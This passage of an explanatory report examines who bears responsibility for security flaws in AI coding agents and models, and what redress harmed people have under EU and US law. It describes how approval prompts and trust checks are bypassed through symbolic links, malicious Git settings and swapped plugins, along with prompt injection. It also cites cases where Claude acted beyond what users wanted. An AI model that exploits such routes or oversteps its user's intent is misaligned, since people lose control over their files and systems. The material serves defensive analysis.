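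Until Anthropic changes the extension, the researcher advises users to check each file's true destination themselves before they approve a request. If this takes ten seconds and 100,000 programmers do it ten times a day, together they would spend nearly 2,800 hours a day on a check that Anthropic has already built into another version of the same product. According to 송, users have installed the extension more than 30 million times.

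### How closely people read approval prompts

Even an accurate prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97 per cent.

A high approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users are careless. Most of the commands were probably safe, and users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Part of the difference between commands and plans must come from taste, because a person can reject a safe plan when they simply want something else.

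Anthropic also ran a more direct test, for which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

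These prompts were accurate, and 86 per cent of the testers still approved them. So displaying the right file name in a case like GhostApproval would mainly help the minority who read prompts. Wiz recommends making writes outside the project look very different from ordinary edits, which might catch more people's attention. Refusing such writes by default would protect everyone, but it would inconvenience programmers who use links on purpose.

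The testers may have been less careful than programmers who have their own files to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing the prompts with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Human reviewers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have made almost no difference in this experiment.

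Outside studies point the same way, although they measure other things. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents and reports that the 400 repeat reviewers approved more and scrutinised less over time. The data cover about seven months, so improvements in the agents' code could explain some of the rise in approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with agents, proposes as a hypothesis for others to test that people review requests less closely as a session goes on.

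Many users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the permission prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

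A vendor that knows its users approve nearly everything can't reasonably rely on approval prompts as its main defence. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in August 2026, when it made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes the classifier as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

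When a classifier approves an action instead of the user, part of the decision moves back to the vendor, which can't defend the action by pointing to the user's approval. But the classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it let through 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every approval prompt, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

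Symbolic links can still cause harm with the classifier in place. As Anthropic first described the design, edits inside the project skip the classifier, so the program must still correctly identify which files are inside. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix in version 2.1.251 for a case where someone could swap a link after the permission check and redirect the agent to a different file.

### Commands that run before the question

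The argument from consent doesn't apply when the software acts before the user has agreed to anything. Several of the seven coding agents in Manifold Security's September 2026 report on Git configurations did this.

Git keeps a settings file inside each project, and one setting can name a helper program for Git to run when it looks for changed files. Coding agents call Git in the background to check a project's state. If an attacker had prepared the settings, the agent would start the attacker's program with the user's full permissions, outside the sandbox and without a prompt. The Hacker News reports that in Claude Code and Hermes Agent this happened before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In Qwen Code it happened before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build at the first keystroke.

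Vendors could fairly point out that Git doesn't copy these settings when someone downloads a project in the usual way, so the victim had to receive the project as a complete folder, for example in an archive or on a USB stick. A careful user might be suspicious of such a folder but would expect the trust question to come first.

Manifold found that the flaw lay in the ordinary software around the model, so vendors could repair it as they would any other bug. Goose, Cursor and Claude Code received fixes. When Manifold retested on 1 September, a second attack route in Claude Code still worked, as did the flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. OpenAI published three CVE records for similar flaws it had already fixed in Codex, and credited three unrelated groups of researchers.

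Customers also can't assume that a repair will last. The security company Sonar noted that Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running one of these Git commands before the trust question in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour in a June 2026 version. Users of VS Code and the JetBrains editors had faced similar flaws in 2021, before AI coding agents were common.

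Customers can also "pin" a plugin to one exact version so that later changes by its author don't reach them, but this precaution failed too, in September 2026. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a plugin's code replace a pinned plugin with a malicious one without the user clicking anything. A vendor might expect a responsible customer to pin plugins, but pinning works only if the vendor's software checks the pin.

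### Ray and the trusted network

Anyscale maintains Ray, a free program that spreads large computing jobs, including training AI models, across many machines. In August 2023, researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found that Ray didn't require a password before accepting jobs, so anyone who could reach its control interface over a network could run code on the machines.

Anyscale closed the report about Ray's missing authentication because Ray was designed to work that way, according to SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework vulnerability emerges*. Bishop Fox (2023) reported that the next release fixed two other flaws but still didn't support authentication. The missing authentication still received an identifier, CVE-2023-48022.

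In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so the supposed flaw lets a person with access to Ray do nothing they couldn't already do. It concluded that customers had to stop attackers at the network level by keeping untrusted machines away from Ray. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that customers would rely on it and neglect the network. It admitted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

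The warning did not prevent attacks on Ray. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* gives a severity score of 9.8 and dates the first attacks to September 2023, before the flaw was public. Oligo, which investigated the attacks, told TechTarget that it had seen the same techniques and attackers in several environments. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes a later campaign that turned AI computing clusters into a self-spreading network of hijacked machines. It puts the number of exposed Ray servers at over 230,000, but this counts possible targets, not victims.

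Anyscale was right that these customers had ignored clear instructions, and a server that accepts jobs from the whole internet usually has other security problems too. But a customer who made one mistake in the network settings had no second barrier, because Ray didn't have one. Anyscale later offered a free tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, according to Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, but customers still had to hear about the tool and run it.

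Ray gained token authentication, a form of password check, in version 2.52.0 in November 2025, two years after Anyscale's promise, but it was off by default. VulnCheck assigned a new CVE identifier to that default setting, and the CVE Program withdrew it within a week. According to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the assignment conflicted with the existing identifier and didn't describe a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". The original record remains in the database, where NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) marks it as disputed. A vendor's account of where its responsibility ends can therefore help determine whether customers see a flaw in the catalogue.

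Another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, could expose even customers who kept Ray off the network. If a programmer ran Ray only on a laptop, where no outside machine could reach it directly, a malicious web page the programmer visited could still send Ray a job through the browser. The programmer had little reason to expect this. Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, and CISA added it to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, giving federal agencies three days to act.

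Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, writes for Anyscale that token authentication would also have stopped this attack. The company now describes isolation and authentication as complementary, and is working towards making authentication the default. Nearly three years after the first dispute, it was still asking each customer to enable authentication themselves.

### Contracts and secure-by-design guidance

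Contracts determine who pays when these protections fail. Standard terms for business software commonly exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap the vendor's total liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. If a firm pays $24,000 a year for a coding assistant and a break-in through the assistant costs it $2 million, the firm would bear at least 98.8 per cent of the loss under such a cap. Free software such as Ray usually comes with no warranty. The law does limit what some contracts can exclude.

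There are good reasons to cap a vendor's liability. A vendor can't know whether a customer will use its assistant on a hobby website or a hospital's records, and unlimited liability for both would make the product more expensive for everyone. A customer with valuable systems can judge their worth better than the vendor and can buy insurance. But a capped vendor bears little of the cost of leaving a flaw in place. Large customers may negotiate a higher cap for security failures, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

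Official guidance starts from the opposite principle, that vendors should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. CISA and security agencies from several other countries asked this of software makers in their 2023 secure-by-design guidance. A product should be safe when it arrives, and the vendor should supply a guide to loosening its protections, with an explanation of the risks, instead of a guide to making it safer. Later that year, the UK's NCSC and CISA applied the same idea to suppliers of AI components in their guidelines for AI systems, because customers further down the supply chain often can't see or assess the risks in those components.

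The guidance is voluntary and leaves customers with duties of their own. Under the AI guidelines, a supplier that can't remove a risk should tell customers what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely. A threat model can provide this information if customers can read it before they buy. AppSec Santa similarly advises customers to ask whether the vendor has told them in writing where its responsibility stops.

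By this standard, Anyscale did fairly well on openness, because it had stated publicly that Ray needed a protected network. It did badly on the default, which gave new customers no authentication. GhostApproval is harder to defend, because the user couldn't see the risk in the prompt and the vendor could remove it for everyone with a modest change. No vendor can yet rule out prompt injection completely, so some of that risk will reach customers however responsible the vendor is.

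Vendors reasonably worry about restricting assistants too much. An assistant that can't run commands or reach outside its folder is safer but much less useful, and frustrated users may switch off every protection. Secure defaults partly address this worry, because people who need more capability can still loosen them. But the YOLO study suggests that users who see too many permission prompts will loosen them just to stop the prompts.

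### What deployers can do about a flaw they can't fix

A deployer has several ways to reduce the risk from an unrepaired flaw. Some work without the vendor's help.

| Measure | What the deployer can do alone | What needs the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions | Run the agent in an isolated environment without valuable passwords | Permission rules inside the product that the software really enforces |
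| Separating untrusted content | Open strangers' files on a disposable machine | Settings that keep outside content away from powerful tools |
| Keeping logs | Record file changes and network traffic on its own machines | Records of what a hosted model read and did |
| Requiring notice | Ask for it before signing | Agreement to the clause, and prompt warnings |
| Declining to deploy | Choose another product or none | Nothing |

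Limiting permissions is the most dependable of these when the limits lie outside the AI product. If an agent runs in an isolated environment (a sandbox) that contains only one project and no login keys, a misleading prompt can't expose files that aren't there. The operating system enforces the limit, so it holds whether or not the vendor accepts that there is a flaw. However, Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because staff must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation.

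Deployers can set limits inside a product, but they depend on the vendor to provide and enforce them. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains how an organisation can share permission rules with all its programmers. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Cursor lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require a further check or deny it. A bug in the vendor's code can stop such rules from working. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records that before version 2.1.7, Claude Code could read a file that the user had explicitly forbidden if it reached the file through a symbolic link.

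Administrators' controls can also fail less visibly. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's classifier mode for the whole organisation, but until version 2.1.251, sessions already running in that mode stayed in it after the instruction arrived. The flaw that Cursor repaired in three days without an advisory was in a feature meant to keep the agent away from a programmer's main working files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. A deployer should test a vendor's controls before relying on them, for example by asking the agent to open a forbidden dummy file.

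Teams can also decide in advance which actions need a person's attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking a person about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. Fewer prompts should leave people with more attention for each, although the study didn't measure this. The paper also proposes ways to undo an agent's actions, which would help after a bad edit but not after an attacker has copied a password.

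Separating untrusted content works well for coding because staff usually know when a project comes from outside. The consultancy Convective's *5 Things We Check Before Pointing a Coding Agent at a Repo* describes checks the firm runs on client projects, including making sure its tools look up a file's real path before writing to it. Separation is much harder for an assistant that handles email or insurance claims, because nearly everything it reads comes from strangers. The deployer may instead have to remove the assistant's ability to send messages or make payments.

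Logs can help a deployer stop an attack sooner and find out what the attacker reached, though they don't prevent it. A deployer can monitor its own machines for changes to login files, whichever program makes them, but it can't monitor the inside of a hosted service in the same way. If an insurer's hosted model suddenly starts rejecting honest claims, only the provider may know whether it changed the model or a filter that week, so the insurer needs the provider's change records.

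A contract can require the provider to share them and to give notice of flaws. A clause that covers only "vulnerabilities" might miss everything the vendor has closed as informative. A more useful clause would cover any change to default protections and any reported behaviour that lets an outsider read or change the customer's data, even if that behaviour falls outside the vendor's threat model. Anthropic has promised to email administrators of its Enterprise customers before the classifier becomes their default. A customer that pays by credit card has little chance of negotiating such terms and must rely on what the vendor publishes.

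The last option is not to deploy the product, or to withdraw it until the vendor acts, as one Cursor customer did in July 2026. This makes sense when a failure would be severe, the deployer can't contain it and the vendor won't commit to a repair. It is also the only measure that puts commercial pressure on the vendor, particularly if several large customers take it at once. But only the organisation can make this choice. An employee may have to use the assistant the company bought, and a claimant whose insurer uses AI has no say in the purchase.

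## Legal duties and redress for people who are harmed

Coordinated disclosure gives a role to finders, vendors and deployers, but none to the people an AI system has harmed. If an insurer's model wrongly marks a claim as fraud, the claimant gets nothing from this process, even if the vendor repairs the model the next day.

Redress for her would have four parts:

- Notice: somebody tells her that an AI system played a part in the decision and may have gone wrong.
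- An answer: she can complain to someone who must look into her case and reply.
- Correction: the insurer reconsiders the claim and deletes the false fraud marker from its records.
- Compensation: somebody pays for the loss that the mistake caused.

A claimant who isn't told about an AI error is unlikely to get other redress, because she won't know to complain. Webber and Newkirk (2026) write in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. A claimant can rarely check an insurer's model herself.

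### Exploited flaws and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. TechTarget lists the compromise of sensitive data as one such incident. Before then, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary sharing, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

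According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

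Most of the Act's other duties apply only from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty already covers products that were on sale before then, according to Jones Day (2026). It continues even after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that a customer's complaint can start the 24-hour clock for warning the authorities. The reporting rules don't require the manufacturer to answer the customer.

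Article 14 of the Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the exploited vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but a national response team may inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. The duty helps a programmer who uses a coding assistant, but not the insurance claimant, who has never used the insurer's software.

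Manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that only researchers have exploited, so Wiz's demonstration of GhostApproval would not trigger the duty on its own. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to repair vulnerabilities without delay, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and provide security updates, normally free of charge, for at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. They must also have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, which many AI vendors in the Edinburgh study lacked.

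The Act covers a remote service only as part of a product, when the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. A coding assistant that runs on a programmer's computer is a product, but a chatbot that people reach only through a website generally isn't. A separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, applies to some online service providers.

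### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

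*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts infrastructure or widely infringes people's rights. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, and the national authority that supervises products must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. The authority also informs the public bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights, but the article does not require anyone to inform the person harmed.

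The Article 73 duty to report incidents in high-risk systems probably applies to almost nothing yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the duty has little practical effect until the rules identifying high-risk systems apply. Most systems already on the market at that point will be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly.

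The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a supervisory body within the Commission.

Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to the authorities, and the July amendments confirm that the AI Office may investigate after such a complaint. The authority can use the information, but the Act doesn't require it to resolve the person's own case. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, according to Mondaq. This helps a customer chatting with an assistant, but it may not help the insurance claimant, because she only fills in a form that the model reads later.

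### Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, deal with much larger harms than a false fraud marker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The events it covers include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

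New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor may find weak safety practices before anyone is hurt, but an audit doesn't identify the people a particular failure has already harmed.

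California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. It doesn't promise them a reply, and only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties for a failure to report.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Who else must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team and ENISA | Affected users |
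| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National supervisory authority | Nobody harmed |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody harmed |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | State authorities | Nobody harmed |

There are good reasons to tell authorities first. They can see a pattern across many companies, order a recall and keep an unrepaired flaw secret. A developer also may not know who was harmed by a mistake in another company's service. The deployer often does know, because it holds the customer's account or the claimant's file, but the American laws on frontier models place their reporting duties on developers.

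### Compensation for defective products

Under product liability law, an injured person can receive compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier products.

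That date excludes existing AI systems only until they are substantially modified. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a substantially modified product counts as new from the day of the modification (Council of the EU, 2024). The modification can come from a software update or from an AI system's continued learning. Courts will have to decide whether a routine new version of a model is a substantial modification.

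The directive covers hosted services more broadly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. It treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the European Union expressly includes AI systems. Free software that volunteers develop outside any business is exempt, so curl's maintainers are not liable under the directive. A company that builds curl into a commercial product can still be liable for a flaw in curl.

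Anyone who suffers damage covered by the directive can claim, even if they never bought or used the product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, so the insurance claimant couldn't use it to recover the money her insurer withheld.

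The directive doesn't settle whether vendors are liable for false answers from chatbots. It excludes information as such, so the publisher of an e-book isn't liable under it for a mistake in the text. If a patient is hurt because a chatbot gave a false drug dose, her lawyer would argue that the software was defective, and the vendor would argue that she had relied on mere information.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With an AI system, this could require expert evidence that few individuals can afford, so the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume the defect or the causal link if, even after disclosure, proving it is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is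 likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

Several defences that vendors have used against finders would be weaker here. A contract can't limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a liability cap between a vendor and a deployer doesn't reduce that person's claim. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The vendor must also expect some carelessness, such as a machine operator losing concentration, an example given in the recitals. This could matter when a coding assistant deletes someone's private photos after a misleading approval prompt, although the court could reduce the award if the user was at fault. The manufacturer owes the same amount even if an attacker contributed to the damage by exploiting a flaw.

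A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, given the most advanced knowledge at the time. That defence shouldn't work for prompt injection, because security specialists have known about the flaw for years, even if nobody could have repaired it. A vendor could more plausibly argue that the product isn't defective, because the law requires only the safety that the public has a right to expect, and no vendor can yet block every attack. A claimant could reply that the public has a right to expect the vendor to limit what an assistant can do when an attack succeeds.

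### A photo shop's assistant reveals an order

Suppose an online photo shop in Ireland has a website assistant built on an American company's hosted AI model. The assistant can look up any order. A stranger manipulates it into revealing one customer's name, home address and pictures of her children. Staff notice the conversation in their logs at 10 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most useful law for this customer, though it was written before chatbots were common. It makes the shop the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. The model company would normally be a "processor", which handles the data on the shop's behalf. If the model company had discovered the leak first, it would have had to tell the shop without undue delay.

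| Who learns of the leak | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Irish data protection authority | 10 a.m. on Thursday, 4 February | Unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| The customer | Without undue delay | Only if the risk to her is likely to be high |
| National response team and ENISA | 10 a.m. on Tuesday, 2 February, for the early warning | Only if the assistant is part of a product, such as the shop's own app |
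| AI Act authorities | No report | A shop assistant of this kind isn't a high-risk system |

A stranger who has a family's address and photographs of the children could plausibly harm them, so the shop should tell the customer promptly. But the shop is the first to judge the risk. If the assistant had revealed only that she had ordered a picture frame, the shop might reasonably decide that the risk was low and not tell her. The authority can overrule the shop if it knows about the leak.

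The notice must describe in plain language the breach, its likely consequences and what the shop has done about it, and must name a contact. It needn't name the model or explain how the attack worked. She can ask the shop which data it holds about her and who has received them, and the shop normally has a month to answer. She can also complain to the data protection authority, and go to court if the authority doesn't handle her complaint or report on its progress within three months. Of the EU laws that apply here, the GDPR comes closest to guaranteeing her an answer.

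In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the deadline for telling the authority from 72 to 96 hours and requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The EU's data protection supervisors supported both changes, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. A higher threshold would spare authorities many trivial reports, but nobody outside the shop would check its decision that a leak was too minor to report.

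The customer can claim compensation from the shop if she shows that it broke the GDPR and that she suffered damage as a result. The EU's Court of Justice made this easier in 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can itself count as damage. The court also held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but an organisation can't escape liability just because an outsider carried out the attack.

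In this example, the shop would struggle to defend its design. The assistant could open every customer's order while talking to a stranger, although the NCSC advises giving a model no more power than the outsider whose text it reads. The shop could have let the assistant show logged-in customers only their own orders. The customer could also claim from the model company, but only if that company had broken its own duties as a processor or ignored the shop's lawful instructions.

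She might not receive much. In a 2024 case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for loss of control over personal data alone. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover that amount. But if the assistant had exposed 10,000 customers, €100 each would come to €1 million, and a consumer organisation might bring their claims together.

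The new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the leak, because it leaves data breaches to other laws. It could apply if the attacker had instead made the assistant delete her only copies of her family photographs. If the shop offered the assistant under its own name, she could claim the full amount from the shop as the assistant's manufacturer or, if the model itself was defective, from the model company as the maker of a component. She would have to show that the deletion cost her money, for example because she paid to recover the photographs. If the shop restored them from a backup at no cost to her, she would have no material loss.

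### When courts hold a company to its chatbot's words

A Canadian tribunal has already decided a dispute over a chatbot's false answer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot, which told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). When he sent a screenshot of the answer, a representative admitted that it was misleading and said the airline would update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused him the discount.

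In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

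The case shows that a deployer can be liable even if nobody explains why the model went wrong. But Moffatt was unusually well placed, because he knew he was using a chatbot, had kept its answer and could use an inexpensive tribunal for small claims. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers elsewhere are considering its implications. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) considers them for South Africa.

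A German ruling in May 2026 extended this kind of responsibility to cover harm to people who had never used the product. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishing companies to subscription scams. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search that produced the summary. The regional court LG München I (2026) found that Google had mixed in information about unrelated companies. It prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

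Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was therefore liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. According to PPC Land, the court rejected this because the summaries are in Google's own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and the victims would otherwise have no remedy. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that the falsehood was ordinary, but the court's theory of liability was unusual.

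The publishers' experience shows that a company can answer a complaint promptly without resolving it. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court granted the injunction 115 days after the first letter, even though Google's system had changed the summary by then. A person without a lawyer might have given up when Google directed them to the form.

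The ruling is an interim injunction and awarded the publishers no compensation. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The court also found that under the AI Act the publishers could only complain to a supervisory authority, so they had to rely on general German law.

A court in the US state of Georgia reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and didn't publish it. The court dismissed Walters's defamation claim, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and partly because he had shown neither fault nor damage. The facts were weaker than in the Munich case, where Google had shown the false claims to the public. The two cases also differ over the value of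 a warning, since OpenAI's warnings helped defeat Walters's claim even though he never saw them.

### Giving affected people a role

The GDPR already gives people a limited right to contest significant decisions that a company makes about them entirely by machine. They can normally demand that a person review the decision and consider their side. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The insurance claimant could therefore argue that a claim is still decided by machine if the claims handler always follows the model's fraud marker.

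The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system played a part in a decision, but this right also depends on the postponed classification. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but doesn't clearly include checking claims for fraud. Extending the right to contest to every significant decision in which AI plays a substantial part would close both gaps.

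The most common objection to such an extension is cost. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, its model marks 2 per cent as fraud, and a quarter of those claimants object. At two hours each, the 500 reviews would take 1,000 hours, or roughly seven months of one employee's time. A large insurer can afford this. The burden would be heavier for a company that makes millions of small decisions, such as a social network that removes posts, so the right should probably depend on how much is at stake for the person.

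Abuse of this right is also easier to control than abuse of public reporting. People have used AI tools to flood curl and Google with reports, and could use them to write complaints too. But only someone with a decision to contest can use this right, so there can't be more objections than decisions. Real fraudsters would also object, and they might learn from a detailed explanation how to avoid detection. The insurer could tell a claimant which facts counted against her, such as a mismatched date, without revealing how the model weighs them.

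The quality of the review is a bigger concern. An insurance employee who reviews hundreds of fraud markers may start to agree with the model too quickly, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did when they approved dangerous commands. A reviewer who sees the claimant's evidence before the model's output might do better. An appeal to an outside body would help when the insurer's staff fail to correct a mistake.

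A public register of flaws would instead help people find out that a flaw may have harmed them. For example, it could show that an assistant had revealed other customers' orders between two dates, so that people could ask whether the leak affected them. It could also help claimants prove that a product was defective. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court may find a product defective because another from the same production series was defective, and a record of similar failures could support the claim that a defect was likely. FLARE-AI can't serve as such a register because it keeps no collection of reports.

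The strongest reason for caution is that attackers would read the register too. The Cyber Resilience Act's confidential reports already create a continuously updated store of unrepaired weaknesses, which cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls "an extraordinary target". A national response team may therefore delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional circumstances. Under the Act, ENISA adds reported flaws to its public vulnerability database once a fix or mitigation is available and the manufacturer agrees.

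Waiting for a repair before publishing a flaw works for curl, but some model flaws have no known fix and might then never be published. A register could instead publish the effect and the protective advice while withholding the method. An entry such as "This assistant may reveal order details to strangers" would give customers the information they need but also show attackers where to look, so the deployer should switch off the assistant's access to orders before the entry appears.

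Companies may also report less if claimants can use their reports in court. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by stating that notifying alone doesn't increase a company's liability. The company can still be liable for the flaw itself, whether or not it reports it.

Few patients or claimants would search a register, so its main readers would probably be journalists, lawyers and consumer groups. Requiring deployers to contact the people they can identify would reach many more of those harmed. A photo shop, for example, has its customer's email address, and an insurer has the claimant's file. The GDPR already requires companies to notify people after a serious data leak, and lawmakers could require the same when a company discovers that a faulty model has wrongly refused someone money, work or care.

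Many of these people would still struggle to prove their claims. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some for discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the Parliament failed to agree. A claimant who learns that a model treated her unfairly may therefore still have to prove her case under national rules written for decisions made by people.

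## Red teaming and the step from laboratory demonstration to real attack

Regulators and courts usually act after an AI system has harmed someone. Red teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make a system fail, can reveal a problem earlier. The vendor then has to decide how urgent the problem is, which a successful demonstration only partly shows.

### What a finding establishes

A red-team finding shows that a failure is possible with a given level of access and effort, and a useful report states both. If the testers could inspect the model's internals and made 50,000 attempts, their success is weak evidence of what a stranger with a free account could do in an afternoon.

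*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) treats the risk of an attack as depending on its impact and likelihood. In this scheme, developers estimate the impact when they write a threat model, and a red team helps assess the likelihood. But a red team can measure only how often an attack succeeds when someone tries it, not how many people will try.

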